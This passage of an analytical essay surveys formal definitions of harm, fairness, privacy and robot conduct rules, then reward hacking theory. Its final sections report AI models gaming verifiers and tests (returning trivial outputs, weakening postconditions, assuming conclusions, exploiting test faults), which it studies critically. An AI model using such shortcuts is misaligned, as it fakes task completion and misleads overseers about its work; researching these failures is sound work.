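Harm is external to the specification, so O contains information that I lacks. A perfect specification would have I(O;I) = H(O), which means that I would determine O completely. It does not, so I(O;I) must be strictly less than H(O).

The first step assumes the conclusion, because "external" has to mean that the specification misses something, which is what Young set out to prove. If "external" meant only that the specification didn't create the fact it describes, a specification could still capture that fact perfectly. For example, whether a number is even doesn't depend on anyone's specification, yet the rule "the last digit is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8" is always right. If half of the numbers are even, H(O) and I(O;I) are both 1 bit. The theorem is also false when every state is harmless, because both quantities are then 0.

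Young suggests testing the inequality by measuring H(O) through human disagreement. In a made-up example with 1,000 medical cases, H(O) is 0.8 bits and a system's predictions capture 0.4 bits, which leaves a gap of 0.4 bits. This would show that one system is imperfect. Entropy also doesn't measure disagreement. If everyone agreed about every case and half the cases were harmful, H(O) would be 1 bit.

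Young's discussion of ambiguity contains a better argument. If half of a population uses "harm" for physical injury only and the other half includes emotional distress, there is no single O for a specification to capture. Young's example is a medical triage AI told to minimise harm, which must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and treating one with a severe injury. Suppose an untreated moderate injury counts as 3 units of harm and an untreated severe one as 10. Treating the five leaves 10 units in total, all for one patient, while treating the one leaves 15 in total but only 3 for each patient. Someone who wants to minimise total harm treats the five, and someone who wants to minimise the greatest individual harm treats the one. Both rules are completely formal, but there is no agreement on which of them "minimise harm" means.

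### Spizzirri's argument about fixed specifications

Spizzirri makes a more careful claim, in three steps:

1. Facts about what people choose don't determine what they ought to choose. The same choice can express a deep conviction, a whim, social pressure or a misunderstanding.
2. Human values are plural, so no consistent ranking represents them completely.
3. Any fixed statement of values will misfit situations that the AI system itself brings about, as with consent.

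Each difficulty has a partial remedy, but Spizzirri argues that the remedies undermine one another. More data about behaviour also contains more conflicts between values. Keeping several objectives side by side requires them to keep their meaning, which the AI system's own effects on the world may change. New data doesn't fix that, because people still express their choices in the old concepts.

Spizzirri concludes that a static specification isn't enough by itself to keep an AI system aligned as it becomes more capable and meets new situations. Spizzirri explicitly leaves open that values could be represented formally, and that someone may yet find a fixed specification that avoids all three problems.

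The first step shows that nobody can confirm a statement of values from behaviour alone, but it doesn't show that every such statement is wrong. The second rules out utility functions but not partial orders. The third is the most persuasive, although a fixed specification could refer to whatever people would accept at the time, much as a fixed program for traffic lights responds to each new car. Spizzirri answers that somebody would have to specify the procedure for finding out what people would accept, which would meet the same difficulties.

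Spizzirri's own proposal is an "open" specification, which keeps revising both its objective and its concepts through contact with people. This is awkward for formal verification because a verifier needs a fixed property to prove, so a proof would have to be about the revision process instead. Spizzirri also admits that values developed this way might drift away from human ones, or that someone might manipulate them.

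Neither paper shows that a formal statement of human values can't exist. Young claims that none can be complete but doesn't prove it, while Spizzirri makes it plausible that a fixed one would become incomplete over time. Both better support the weaker conclusion that nobody could know that a given statement was right. The same is true of a specification for a sorting routine, but people who look at a badly sorted list agree at once that it is wrong.

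### What an incomplete statement can do

There are three possibilities for a specification of safe AI:

- It is formally specifiable: people can write it down and also find a version that a computer can work with.
- It is specifiable only informally: people can state it in philosophical or even mathematical terms, but can't turn it into a version that a computer can use.
- It isn't specifiable: nobody will ever write it down.

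Formal verification applies only in the first case. Human values as a whole are not currently in that case, and none of the arguments above settles whether they belong in the second or the third. The boundary can also move, as it did for compilers once people had the right tools. Le Charlier and Flener (1998) go further and argue that no specification can be strictly formal, because its job is to link a formal program to an informal purpose. But they include this link in what they mean by "specification", and their argument applies to sorting routines as much as to human values.

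Engineers can formalise one part of what people want and leave out the rest. Galois gives the example of Rust, a programming language whose compiler guarantees that ordinary programs won't make memory errors. That guarantee covers a very small part of what anyone wants from a program, but it is still worth having. A single test is also a partial specification, and developers use tests because each one helps immediately and takes little effort. Researchers have also proposed working definitions of harm and fairness, which cover more but are easier to dispute.

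Young anticipates the objection that doctors make life-and-death decisions without a complete definition of harm, and replies that AI systems act faster, on a larger scale and in every area of life. These differences are a good reason not to mistake a partial statement for a complete one. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) derives conditions under which an imperfect statement lets through even an agent with catastrophic values.

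A partial statement needs much less agreement than a complete one. In the medical example, leaving all six patients untreated gives a total harm of 25 and a harm of 10 to the worst-off patient. This is not the best option under either rule. People who disagree about whom to treat could therefore still agree on a specification that requires the system to treat somebody.

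## Formal definitions of single values: harm, fairness, privacy and rules of conduct

Human values as a whole have no accepted formal definition, but researchers have formally defined several individual values. Their definitions of harm, fairness and privacy are precise enough to support proofs, and groups of lawyers, ethicists and engineers have translated rules of conduct for robots into logic. This work has exposed conflicts that people hadn't noticed. But each definition needs an input that somebody has to choose, and a different choice can reverse the result.

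### Harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern note in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) that the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act mentioned harm more than 25 times, and that some of the people the Commission consulted wanted a definition. Philosophers had not agreed on one. Ben Bradley had called the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it.

The obvious definition of harm, that an action harms somebody if they would have been better off without it, goes wrong in two stories about Batman that Beckers and colleagues discuss. In the first, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. The definition counts this as harm because Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. In the second, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. The definition implies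 that the heart attack did him no harm, because he would have died anyway.

Their own definition uses a causal model, which is a list of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. One of the variables is the outcome. Each outcome has a utility u between 0 and 1, and the model also includes a default utility d, roughly what the person was entitled to expect. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

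- H1: u(o) < d, where o is the actual outcome.
- H2: the action, rather than some alternative, caused o rather than an outcome o′ with u(o) < u(o′).

Testing H2 means replacing the action with the alternative, solving the equations again and checking whether o′ follows. The test may hold other variables at their actual values. In the cannonball story, the ball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. Holding that fact fixed and removing the heart attack leaves Batman alive, so the heart attack harmed him. H1 fails in Robin's case because he wasn't entitled to golf clubs, so his utility without them isn't below the default.

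The choice of the default d can determine whether an action counts as harm. Suppose Batman doesn't tip a waiter, whose utility is 0.5 without the tip and would be 0.6 with it. H2 holds because the waiter would have been better off with the tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, a reasonable default is 0.6. The waiter's utility is below that, so Batman harmed him. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the default is 0.5. The waiter's utility is not below that, so Batman did no harm, even though the causes and utilities are the same in both countries. Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage and give no general method for choosing d. They expect people who disagree about euthanasia, for example, to disagree about the default.

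Once someone has specified the model, a program can determine whether an action causes harm by checking all the alternatives. This is slow for large models, but Beckers and colleagues expect most models of harm to be small. In principle, engineers could then prove that a controller never harms anyone in the model.

Beckers and colleagues' self-driving car example shows that the wording of such a property matters. The car detects a stationary vehicle that it will hit in 8 seconds. Its manufacturer assumes drivers need 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures Bob, the driver. Bob's utility is 0.5. It would have been 0 if the car had hit the vehicle and 1 if he had not been injured. The default utility is 1. In the model, the car can only hit the fence or do nothing.

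H1 holds because 0.5 < 1. The test for H2 changes the car's action to "do nothing" while holding fixed the fact that the car did not hit the stationary vehicle. Bob is then uninjured, so by this definition the car harmed him. But many people would say the car saved Bob from something worse. Beckers and colleagues therefore define strict harm, which also requires the actual outcome to be no better than what would really have followed from the alternative. Doing nothing would really have led to a utility of 0, so hitting the fence isn't strict harm.

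Doing nothing would also have harmed Bob, so no controller can satisfy "never harm Bob" in this model. The car that hits the fence does satisfy "never strictly harm Bob". But Bob says he could have swerved around the vehicle if the car had alerted him. If the model includes alerting Bob as a third option, with a utility of 1, hitting the fence becomes strict harm. Bob and the manufacturer can prove opposite verdicts from the same definition because they disagree about what the car could have done.

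The definition also gives odd results when every option is terrible. Suppose a parent must choose which of two children will live, and chooses the first. If we hold fixed that the first child lives but switch the choice to the second, both children live. Either choice therefore counts as strict harm, although no choice could have saved both.

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) define harm by comparing an action with a default action instead of a default utility. They argue, using the case of a drowning soldier, that Beckers and colleagues' definition finds harm where there is none. Beckers and colleagues also have a counterexample to the rival definition, in which a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the definition implies that the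 doctor did no harm, which is hard to believe.

### Fairness

Some American courts use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica examined one such product, COMPAS, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these findings are compatible. Given the data, a label that was equally reliable for both groups had to produce some imbalance of the kind ProPublica found.

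The argument needs four quantities for each group:

- p, the base rate: the share of the group who reoffend
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend
- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of people who don't reoffend but have a high-risk label
- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of people who reoffend but have a low-risk label

The false positive rate (FPR) is calculated among people who don't reoffend, and the false negative rate (FNR) among people who do. Northpointe's criterion, predictive parity, requires the groups to have the same positive predictive value (PPV). Error rate balance requires them to have the same FPR and the same FNR.

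In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and pN(1 − FNR) of those have a high-risk label. The other (1 − p)N don't reoffend, and (1 − p)N · FPR of those have a high-risk label by mistake. The ratio of mistaken labels to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

(1 − p) · FPR / (p · (1 − FNR)) = (1 − PPV)/PPV

and rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The only escape is software that never gives a high-risk label by mistake. Here are two groups of 700 people with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.4:

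| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| People who reoffend | 350 | 210 |
| Of these, with a high-risk label | 210 | 126 |
| People who don't reoffend | 350 | 490 |
| Of these, with a high-risk label | 90 | 54 |
| PPV | 210 of 300 (70%) | 126 of 180 (70%) |
| FNR | 140 of 350 (40%) | 84 of 210 (40%) |
| FPR | 90 of 350 (26%) | 54 of 490 (11%) |

If a high-risk label adds 12 months to a sentence, people in group A who would not have reoffended serve about 1.8 months more on average than their counterparts in group B.

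Chouldechova used records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were the same for both groups, these base rates would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was larger because the false negative rates also differed.

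A court could equalise the error rates by using a different threshold for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a case with base rates of 50 percent in group A and 30 percent in group B, where a given score means the same risk in both groups. A single threshold of 0.50 gives false positive rates of 26.7 percent in group A and 9.3 percent in group B. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9 percent and brings its false negative rate close to group A's. But Chouldechova's identity then gives group B a PPV of only about 54 percent, compared with 73 percent for group A. A person with a 40 percent risk is labelled high-risk in group B but not in group A, which many people would call unfair.

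Equal error rates can mislead in another way. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that a group's false positive rate can fall just because the group contains more people who don't reoffend. Suppose the police arrest another 140 people from group A, all of whom are labeled low-risk and don't reoffend. The 90 people wrongly labeled high-risk are now among 490 who don't reoffend instead of 350, so the rate falls from 26 to 18 percent. The gap between the groups has narrowed, even though the same 90 people still have the wrong label and the police have arrested 140 more.

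A verifier could prove that a system satisfies predictive parity on a set of records. If the base rates differ between groups and some labels are mistaken, the same proof shows that the system violates error rate balance. Anyone who certifies the system as fair because it satisfies predictive parity has decided that a label should be equally reliable for every group, even if people who won't reoffend then face different risks of a longer sentence depending on their group. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

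### Privacy

Removing names from a dataset often doesn't hide who is in it. In one collection of location records without names, four times and places were enough to pick out 95 percent of the people. Differential privacy is a formal property that rules out such leaks. It applies to a randomised procedure M that takes a dataset and publishes something about it. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible outputs,

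P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ S)

Under ε-differential privacy, changing one person's record can't make any result more than e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy but usually makes the results less accurate.

For example, a survey might ask people whether they use illegal drugs. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A drug user then says "yes" with probability 3/4, and anyone else with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A "yes" doesn't prove that the person uses drugs, but researchers can still estimate the share q of drug users. The expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + q/2, so if 40 percent answer "yes", researchers would estimate that 30 percent use drugs.

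The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, and no further analysis of the published result can weaken it. If the same people take part in two surveys that satisfy the definition with ε₁ and ε₂, the combined results satisfy it with ε₁ + ε₂.

Differential privacy doesn't always match what people mean by privacy. Suppose a differentially private study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer then charges smokers more. A smoker who took part may feel that the study exposed them, but the insurer would almost certainly have learned the same thing without their record. Few people would object to publishing the exact number of diabetics in a city, but doing so violates the definition for every value of its privacy parameter, ε, because changing one record can change the probability of a result from 1 to 0. The definition also doesn't set a value for ε. A proof with ε = 10 is valid,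 but it allows one person's record to make a result about 22,000 times as likely.

*Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019) compares differential privacy with the legal concept of "singling out". The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, doesn't restrict the use of anonymous data. Judging whether data is anonymous requires considering whether anyone could identify a person by means such as singling out, but the law doesn't define that term.

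In Cohen and Nissim's model, an attacker sees what M publishes and then writes a description. The description isolates somebody if it fits exactly one row of the original dataset. No procedure can prevent this entirely, because an attacker can succeed by luck. In a dataset of 365 random Americans, the description "born on March 15th" fits exactly one person with probability

365 · (1/365) · (364/365)³⁶⁴ ≈ 37%

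even if M publishes nothing. But a flat limit of 37 percent would be useless, because a procedure that published somebody's full record 20 percent of the time would pass. Cohen and Nissim therefore let the limit depend on how rare the description is. If it fits one person in a million, luck isolates someone in this dataset only about 0.04 percent of the time. An attacker who succeeds 10 percent of the time with descriptions this rare must have learned something from M. A procedure prevents what they call predicate singling out if no attacker can use it to do much better than luck with very rare descriptions.

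They prove that differential privacy prevents such attacks and that k-anonymity, a popular technique, does not. With k-anonymity, the publisher blurs the records until each one looks the same as at least k − 1 others. Suppose k is 5 and the published data shows five women aged 30 to 34 from one village, all with asthma. The attacker adds to this description a condition that one person in five meets by chance, such as being born in the first six days of a month. The probability that exactly one of the five women meets it is 5 · (1/5) · (4/5)⁴, or about 41 percent. (With a condition that one person in k meets, the probability approaches 37 percent as k grows.) Without the published data, a description this specific would almost never isolate anyone.

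The Article 29 Working Party, an official European advisory body on data protection, had reached roughly the opposite conclusion. It held that k-anonymity removed the risk of singling out, while differential privacy "may not" present that risk. Cohen and Nissim argue against treating this judgement as evidence of what the law means by singling out, because the Working Party gave no mathematical analysis and because defining privacy as whatever a particular technique provides has worked badly before. I think they are right, although they accept that the legal text allows other formalisations.

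They also acknowledge that their definition assumes the rows are independent random samples and doesn't cover other risks, such as linking two datasets or inferring a secret about someone. Two procedures that each satisfy the definition can violate it when combined. For example, one might publish a secret key computed from part of the dataset, while the other publishes the last row encrypted with that key.

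*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) calls differential privacy an "upper bound" on realistic notions of privacy, and it calls Cohen and Nissim's test, security against singling out, a "lower bound". A procedure that fails the test is very unlikely to produce anonymous data, but one that passes may still not be private enough. Lawyers still have to decide what the law requires between these two bounds.

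### Rules of conduct for robots

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how to turn these norms, known as SLEEC norms, into rules for a particular system. SLEEC rules govern how a system responds to specific conditions and don't set its overall goals (*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, 2026).

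Their main example is ALMI, a prototype care robot that helps a user with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook, and calls for help in an emergency. Ethicists, lawyers, developers and users first agree on principles, such as respect for the user's autonomy. They then choose a proxy for each principle and connect it to something that the robot can detect. The proxy for autonomy is the user's assent, which the robot detects through speech recognition. Finally, they write rules in a restricted language that looks much like English. In plain words, two of the rules are:

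- Fire rule: when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- Fall rule: when the user is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the user doesn't assent, in which case don't call for 4 minutes.

A program translates the rules into logic. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, give the example of a robot that must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the user is underdressed. In slightly simplified form, this becomes

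∀t: request(t) ∧ ¬underdressed(t) → ∃t′: open(t′) ∧ t ≤ t′ ≤ t + 30

where ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is some" and ¬ means "not". Most people would read the original rule as protecting the user's privacy. But if the user is underdressed, the formula only removes the duty to open the curtains, and the robot may still open them. To forbid it, somebody has to add that the robot must then keep them closed. A rule can also have several exceptions, for instance if the curtains should open after all when an undressed user is highly distressed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) points out that earlier formalisations treated "unless" as a kind of "or", which leads to logical inconsistencies in such rules.

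Feng and colleagues' tool looks for four kinds of problem:

- Conflict: in some situation, the robot can't obey all the rules.
- Redundancy: a rule could go without allowing any new behaviour.
- Over-restrictiveness: the rules exclude something that the robot should be able to do.
- Insufficiency: the rules allow something that people want to prevent.

The rules for ALMI contain a conflict. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The fire rule requires a call by the third minute, but the fall rule forbids one until the fourth. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute so the robot always has time to obey the fire rule. Designers could also let a fire override the user's refusal at once, which would also remove the conflict. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*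 (2026) interprets a similar conflict as a trade-off between avoiding harm and respecting the user's autonomy and privacy.

The fall rule is also over-restrictive. An unconscious person can't assent, so the rule forbids the robot from calling for help when the call is most urgent. The revised rule applies the ban only if the user responds to the robot but doesn't assent. To follow it, the robot needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer. The revised rule still doesn't settle what the robot should do after a minute if the user is awake and keeps refusing.

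Feng and colleagues tested the tool on nine projects, including a robot that dresses people, a drone that looks for tree diseases and a system that directs patients in an emergency department. Eight people, among them an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules, then reviewed and agreed on them by hand. The rules still contained 62 problems. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports 40 problems in what seem to be the same 233 rules and doesn't explain the difference. Even the lower figure is about one problem for every six rules, so the checks are useful. But the eight people co-wrote the paper, though they didn't develop the tool, and other groups might make more or fewer mistakes.

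The tool can find conflicts and redundancies from the rules alone. To look for the other problems, it needs formal descriptions of what people want to allow or prevent, and these can be wrong too. For example, one formula in Feng and colleagues' paper describes somebody asking for open curtains while not underdressed. The paper uses it first as a privacy concern and later as desirable behaviour, and the tool accepts it in both roles.

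People also have to understand the results. Kolyakov and colleagues improved the tool's explanations and tested them on a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer. All four resolved problems faster than with the old version, although part of the gain came from an autocomplete feature. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes the use of a language model to help people resolve conflicts and redundancies.

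Once the rules are settled, engineers can verify a robot's design against them. In one possible design for ALMI, the robot finishes fetching ingredients before it reacts to a fall. The verifier finds a run in which more than four minutes pass before the robot calls for help. On a naive reading, a robot that never noticed a fall would satisfy the fall rule, because the rule would never be triggered. Calinescu and colleagues therefore require a compliant robot to monitor its surroundings for the events that trigger its rules.

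### The inputs that people choose

Formal definitions can make a disagreement much easier to understand. ProPublica and Northpointe seemed to contradict each other about COMPAS, but given Chouldechova's identity, they could accept the same figures and argue about which rates should be equal. Similarly, Bob and the car's manufacturer could agree on the definition of harm and argue about whether the car should have been able to alert him.

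One could also formalise the choice of default utility, for instance by setting a waiter's default to their average utility over the past year. But if the restaurant had kept the waiters' tips all year, losing tips would count as normal under this rule. People would then have to decide whether to keep the rule.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates SLEEC rules into a form that standard logic tools can use, still calls for an ethical review of the whole system. Calinescu and colleagues say it is hard to tell when a set of rules is sufficient and people need better methods for settling disagreements about values. They recommend cancelling a robot if the people involved can't agree on its rules, and they consider cancellation a good outcome in that case.

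## What happens when an AI system optimises an incomplete specification

seL4's developers wanted a working kernel, so they had no reason to write a scheduler that always idles, although their abstract specification allows one. But suppose engineers train an AI system to write schedulers, and reward it for satisfying the specification while using as little electricity as possible. Always idling would then get an excellent score.

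Programmers usually fill the gaps in a specification with their own sense of what people want. A system that searches for high scores will use anything the specification leaves open if that raises the score. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes the same problem in public policy: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective, and an AI system that was supposed to win a boat race but went round in circles collecting power-ups.

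### An example with two quantities

Suppose people care about two quantities, a and b, and the true value of a situation is √a + √b, so each extra unit of either quantity is worth less than the one before. Neither quantity can be negative, and they share a budget of 100, so a + b ≤ 100. The specification rewards only a.

| a | b | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 10.95 |
| 70 | 30 | 70 | 13.84 |
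| 80 | 20 | 80 | 13.42 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 10.95 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.00 |

The system starts at (30, 30) with 40 units of the budget unspent. It spends them on a, and people benefit. From (70, 30), it can raise a only by taking from b, and the true value falls, slowly at first. People end up worse off than at the start only when the system takes the last unit of b. Someone who had checked the results up to (70, 30) would have had good evidence that a was a reliable proxy.

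Engineers could add the constraint b ≥ 20 and prove that the system obeys it. The system then stops at (80, 20), where the true value is 13.42. But suppose people also care about a third quantity, c, which the specification omits. The true value is then √a + √b + √c, and all three quantities share the budget. If the system starts at (30, 30, 30), where the true value is 16.43, it moves to (80, 20, 0), where the true value is 13.42. This leaves people worse off, even though the proof is still valid.

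### When optimising a proxy must end badly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. They describe the world by L attributes that people care about, and a system whose reward mentions only some of them. Their theorem assumes the following:

- People's utility U rises with every attribute.
- The attributes compete, because raising any one of them uses up some of a shared allowance.
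- The reward rises with every attribute it mentions, never changes, and the system pushes it as high as possible.
- For every level of utility u, the set of possible states with utility at least u is compact. Roughly, this means that a big enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u.
- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

Under these assumptions, people's utility ends at or below any given u, as long as the floor under the unmentioned attribute is low enough for that u.

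The proof starts with the set of all possible states worth at least u to people. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest reward in the set. Slightly lowering an unmentioned attribute of that state frees resources to increase a rewarded one. The new state is possible and has a higher reward, so it must be outside the set, which means people value it at less than u. A system that keeps raising the reward therefore has to leave the set.

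This result depends largely on competition for resources. If raising a didn't use anything that b needs, the system would have no reason to lower b. The result also depends on how low b can fall. If b couldn't fall below 5 in the two-quantity example, the system would stop at (95, 5), worth 11.98, which is still better than the start. The compactness condition excludes cases where a trade stays harmless however far it goes. If the true value were a + b, for example, giving up a unit of b for a unit of a would never make people worse off.

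Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is to have the system leave every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was, so that a suitable reward rises only when people's utility does. This is hard to arrange because nobody has a list of the unmentioned attributes. The second is to change the reward as the situation changes. At (70, 30), one more unit of b is worth more than one more unit of a, so a person could start rewarding b instead. The system could then move towards (50, 50), the best possible state, worth 14.14. This works only if the system wastes nothing and acts slowly enough for people to react. If it can waste resources, it might destroy a great deal of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, and people can rule out a loss only by switching it off immediately.

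### When a proxy cannot be exploited

Skalse and colleagues ask a stricter question: could improving the proxy ever make things worse? A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the average total reward that the policy π earns. A proxy and a true reward function are "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In other words, the proxy prefers π′ although π is really better.

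"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, the proxy and the true reward are hackable, because the proxy scores cleaning the attic higher than cleaning both other rooms, which the owner values more. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the two rewards are unhackable, as long as the robot definitely cleans or definitely skips each room.

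But suppose the robot can also act at random. It could clean the attic with probability one half and do nothing else, which is worth 0.5 under both reward functions. Or it could clean just the kitchen, which is worth 0 under the proxy and 1 to the owner. The first policy scores higher under the proxy, but the owner prefers the second, so the pair of reward functions is now hackable.

If every random policy is allowed, a proxy and the true reward function form an unhackable pair only if they rank all policies in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same value. Allowing only policies that are nearly optimal according to the proxy doesn't remove this restriction. But if the robot can choose only from a finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, some proxy always forms an unhackable pair with the true reward function, even though it ranks the policies differently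 and doesn't give them all the same value. This proxy isn't guaranteed to be simpler than the true reward function or easier to write down.

The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A robot that learns to wash dishes is unlikely to discover a policy that solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, but the existence of such a policy makes the pair of reward functions hackable. In the cleaning example, a robot that maximises the two-room proxy still cleans two rooms, and though it may neglect the kitchen, it has no reason to make it dirtier. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every pair of policies, but it doesn't predict harm. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

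### What later work changed

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by comparison with one base policy, such as typical human driving, instead of comparing all policies. Reward hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. If the base policy keeps a and b close to 30, rewarding a alone leads to reward hacking, because the system ends with a true reward of 10. Adding the constraint b ≥ 20 prevents this by raising the true reward to 13.42. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a guarantee of this kind for the rewards that its method repairs.

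Suppose a proxy equals the true goal plus an error, and a system picks the highest-scoring of a million options. The chosen option may be very good, or it may have a very large error. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the risk that strong optimisation goes wrong depends mainly on which of the two has the heavier tail, meaning that extreme values are less rare. Optimisation stays useful if the goal has the heavier tail, but further optimisation can become useless or actively harmful if the error does. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the earlier assumption that goal and error are independent, and find that dependence doesn't change the type of effect when both tails are light. They also construct a case with a heavy-tailed error in which over-optimisation occurs. These results improve on the claim that proxies always fail, but to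 use them engineers would have to know how the errors in their proxy are distributed, including in situations they have never seen.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study very capable systems that pursue fixed objectives, which score outcomes and not the actions that lead to them. Under their conditions, a capable enough system causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random or simple behaviour is safe, as when an untrained robot falls over, but a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world to satisfy it.

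This conclusion rests largely on the empirical assumption that competently pursuing an unrelated objective is far worse for people than doing nothing useful. That seems plausible for an extremely powerful system, but it is little guide to where current systems stand. Marklund and colleagues also prove that the right limit on capability produces valuable outcomes. Likewise, in the two-quantity example, a system too weak to push a past 70 would leave people with 13.84.

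### Weak specifications as training targets

Engineers now use verifiers to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The quality of the specification affects what the model learns. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model to write Dafny programs that satisfied given specifications. The model's average reward on tasks it hadn't trained on rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

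Some of this improvement came from shortcuts. One programming problem had a specification that required only a result of at least 0, so the model returned 0, which is useless to anyone who wanted the problem solved. In another task, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. That program gives the right answer but defeats the purpose of the exercise. Tan's diagnosis rests on five logged tasks, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from such shortcuts. He then removed tasks with unfaithful, revealing or trivial specifications from a larger collection, which left 1,149 of 2,334. In a new run on these, the best reward was only 0.247.

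A model that can edit the specification has an even easier way to pass verification. It can weaken the postcondition, narrow the precondition, or tell the verifier to assume what the model should have proved (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*). In the paper's training set-up, a separate audit compares the specification with the original and looks for unproved assumptions. A complete honest proof scores between 2 and 3 and a partial one between 0 and 1. A program that passes with an altered specification scores 0 at most, and one that assumes its conclusion scores −2 or less, so cheating never scores higher than an honest attempt.

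The audit protects the specification from the model, but it can't detect that the specification was already wrong. In one of Ma and colleagues' experiments, the model had to repair a real software project and also write a program describing the repaired behaviour. The verifier checked this program but not the repair itself. At best, 88.1 percent of the programs passed verification with their specifications intact, but only 72.5 percent of the repairs passed the project's own tests.

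When models write specifications, a common risk is that the specifications are empty. *SpecRL* (2026) notes that a trivial specification that verifies can score higher than a meaningful one that doesn't, and gives trivial ones no reward. *AuXSpec* (2026) also needs several rules, each of which blocks one shortcut. *ExVerus* (2026) found that many tasks in a synthetic dataset had conditions that were always true, and kept 67 tasks after filtering.

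A model may write an empty specification for reasons other than exploiting its reward. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for writing verified code. The verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the programs on one benchmark, but 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The researchers attribute this to the examples in the prompt, which also had no postconditions. Their own system always includes a link to a separate specification, but 11.48 percent of its verified programs on one benchmark and 14.82 percent on another still failed hidden tests.

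### Models that exploit their tests

Most AI systems that write code work towards tests rather than proofs. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that it had tried to estimate the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same set-up, either by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbade.

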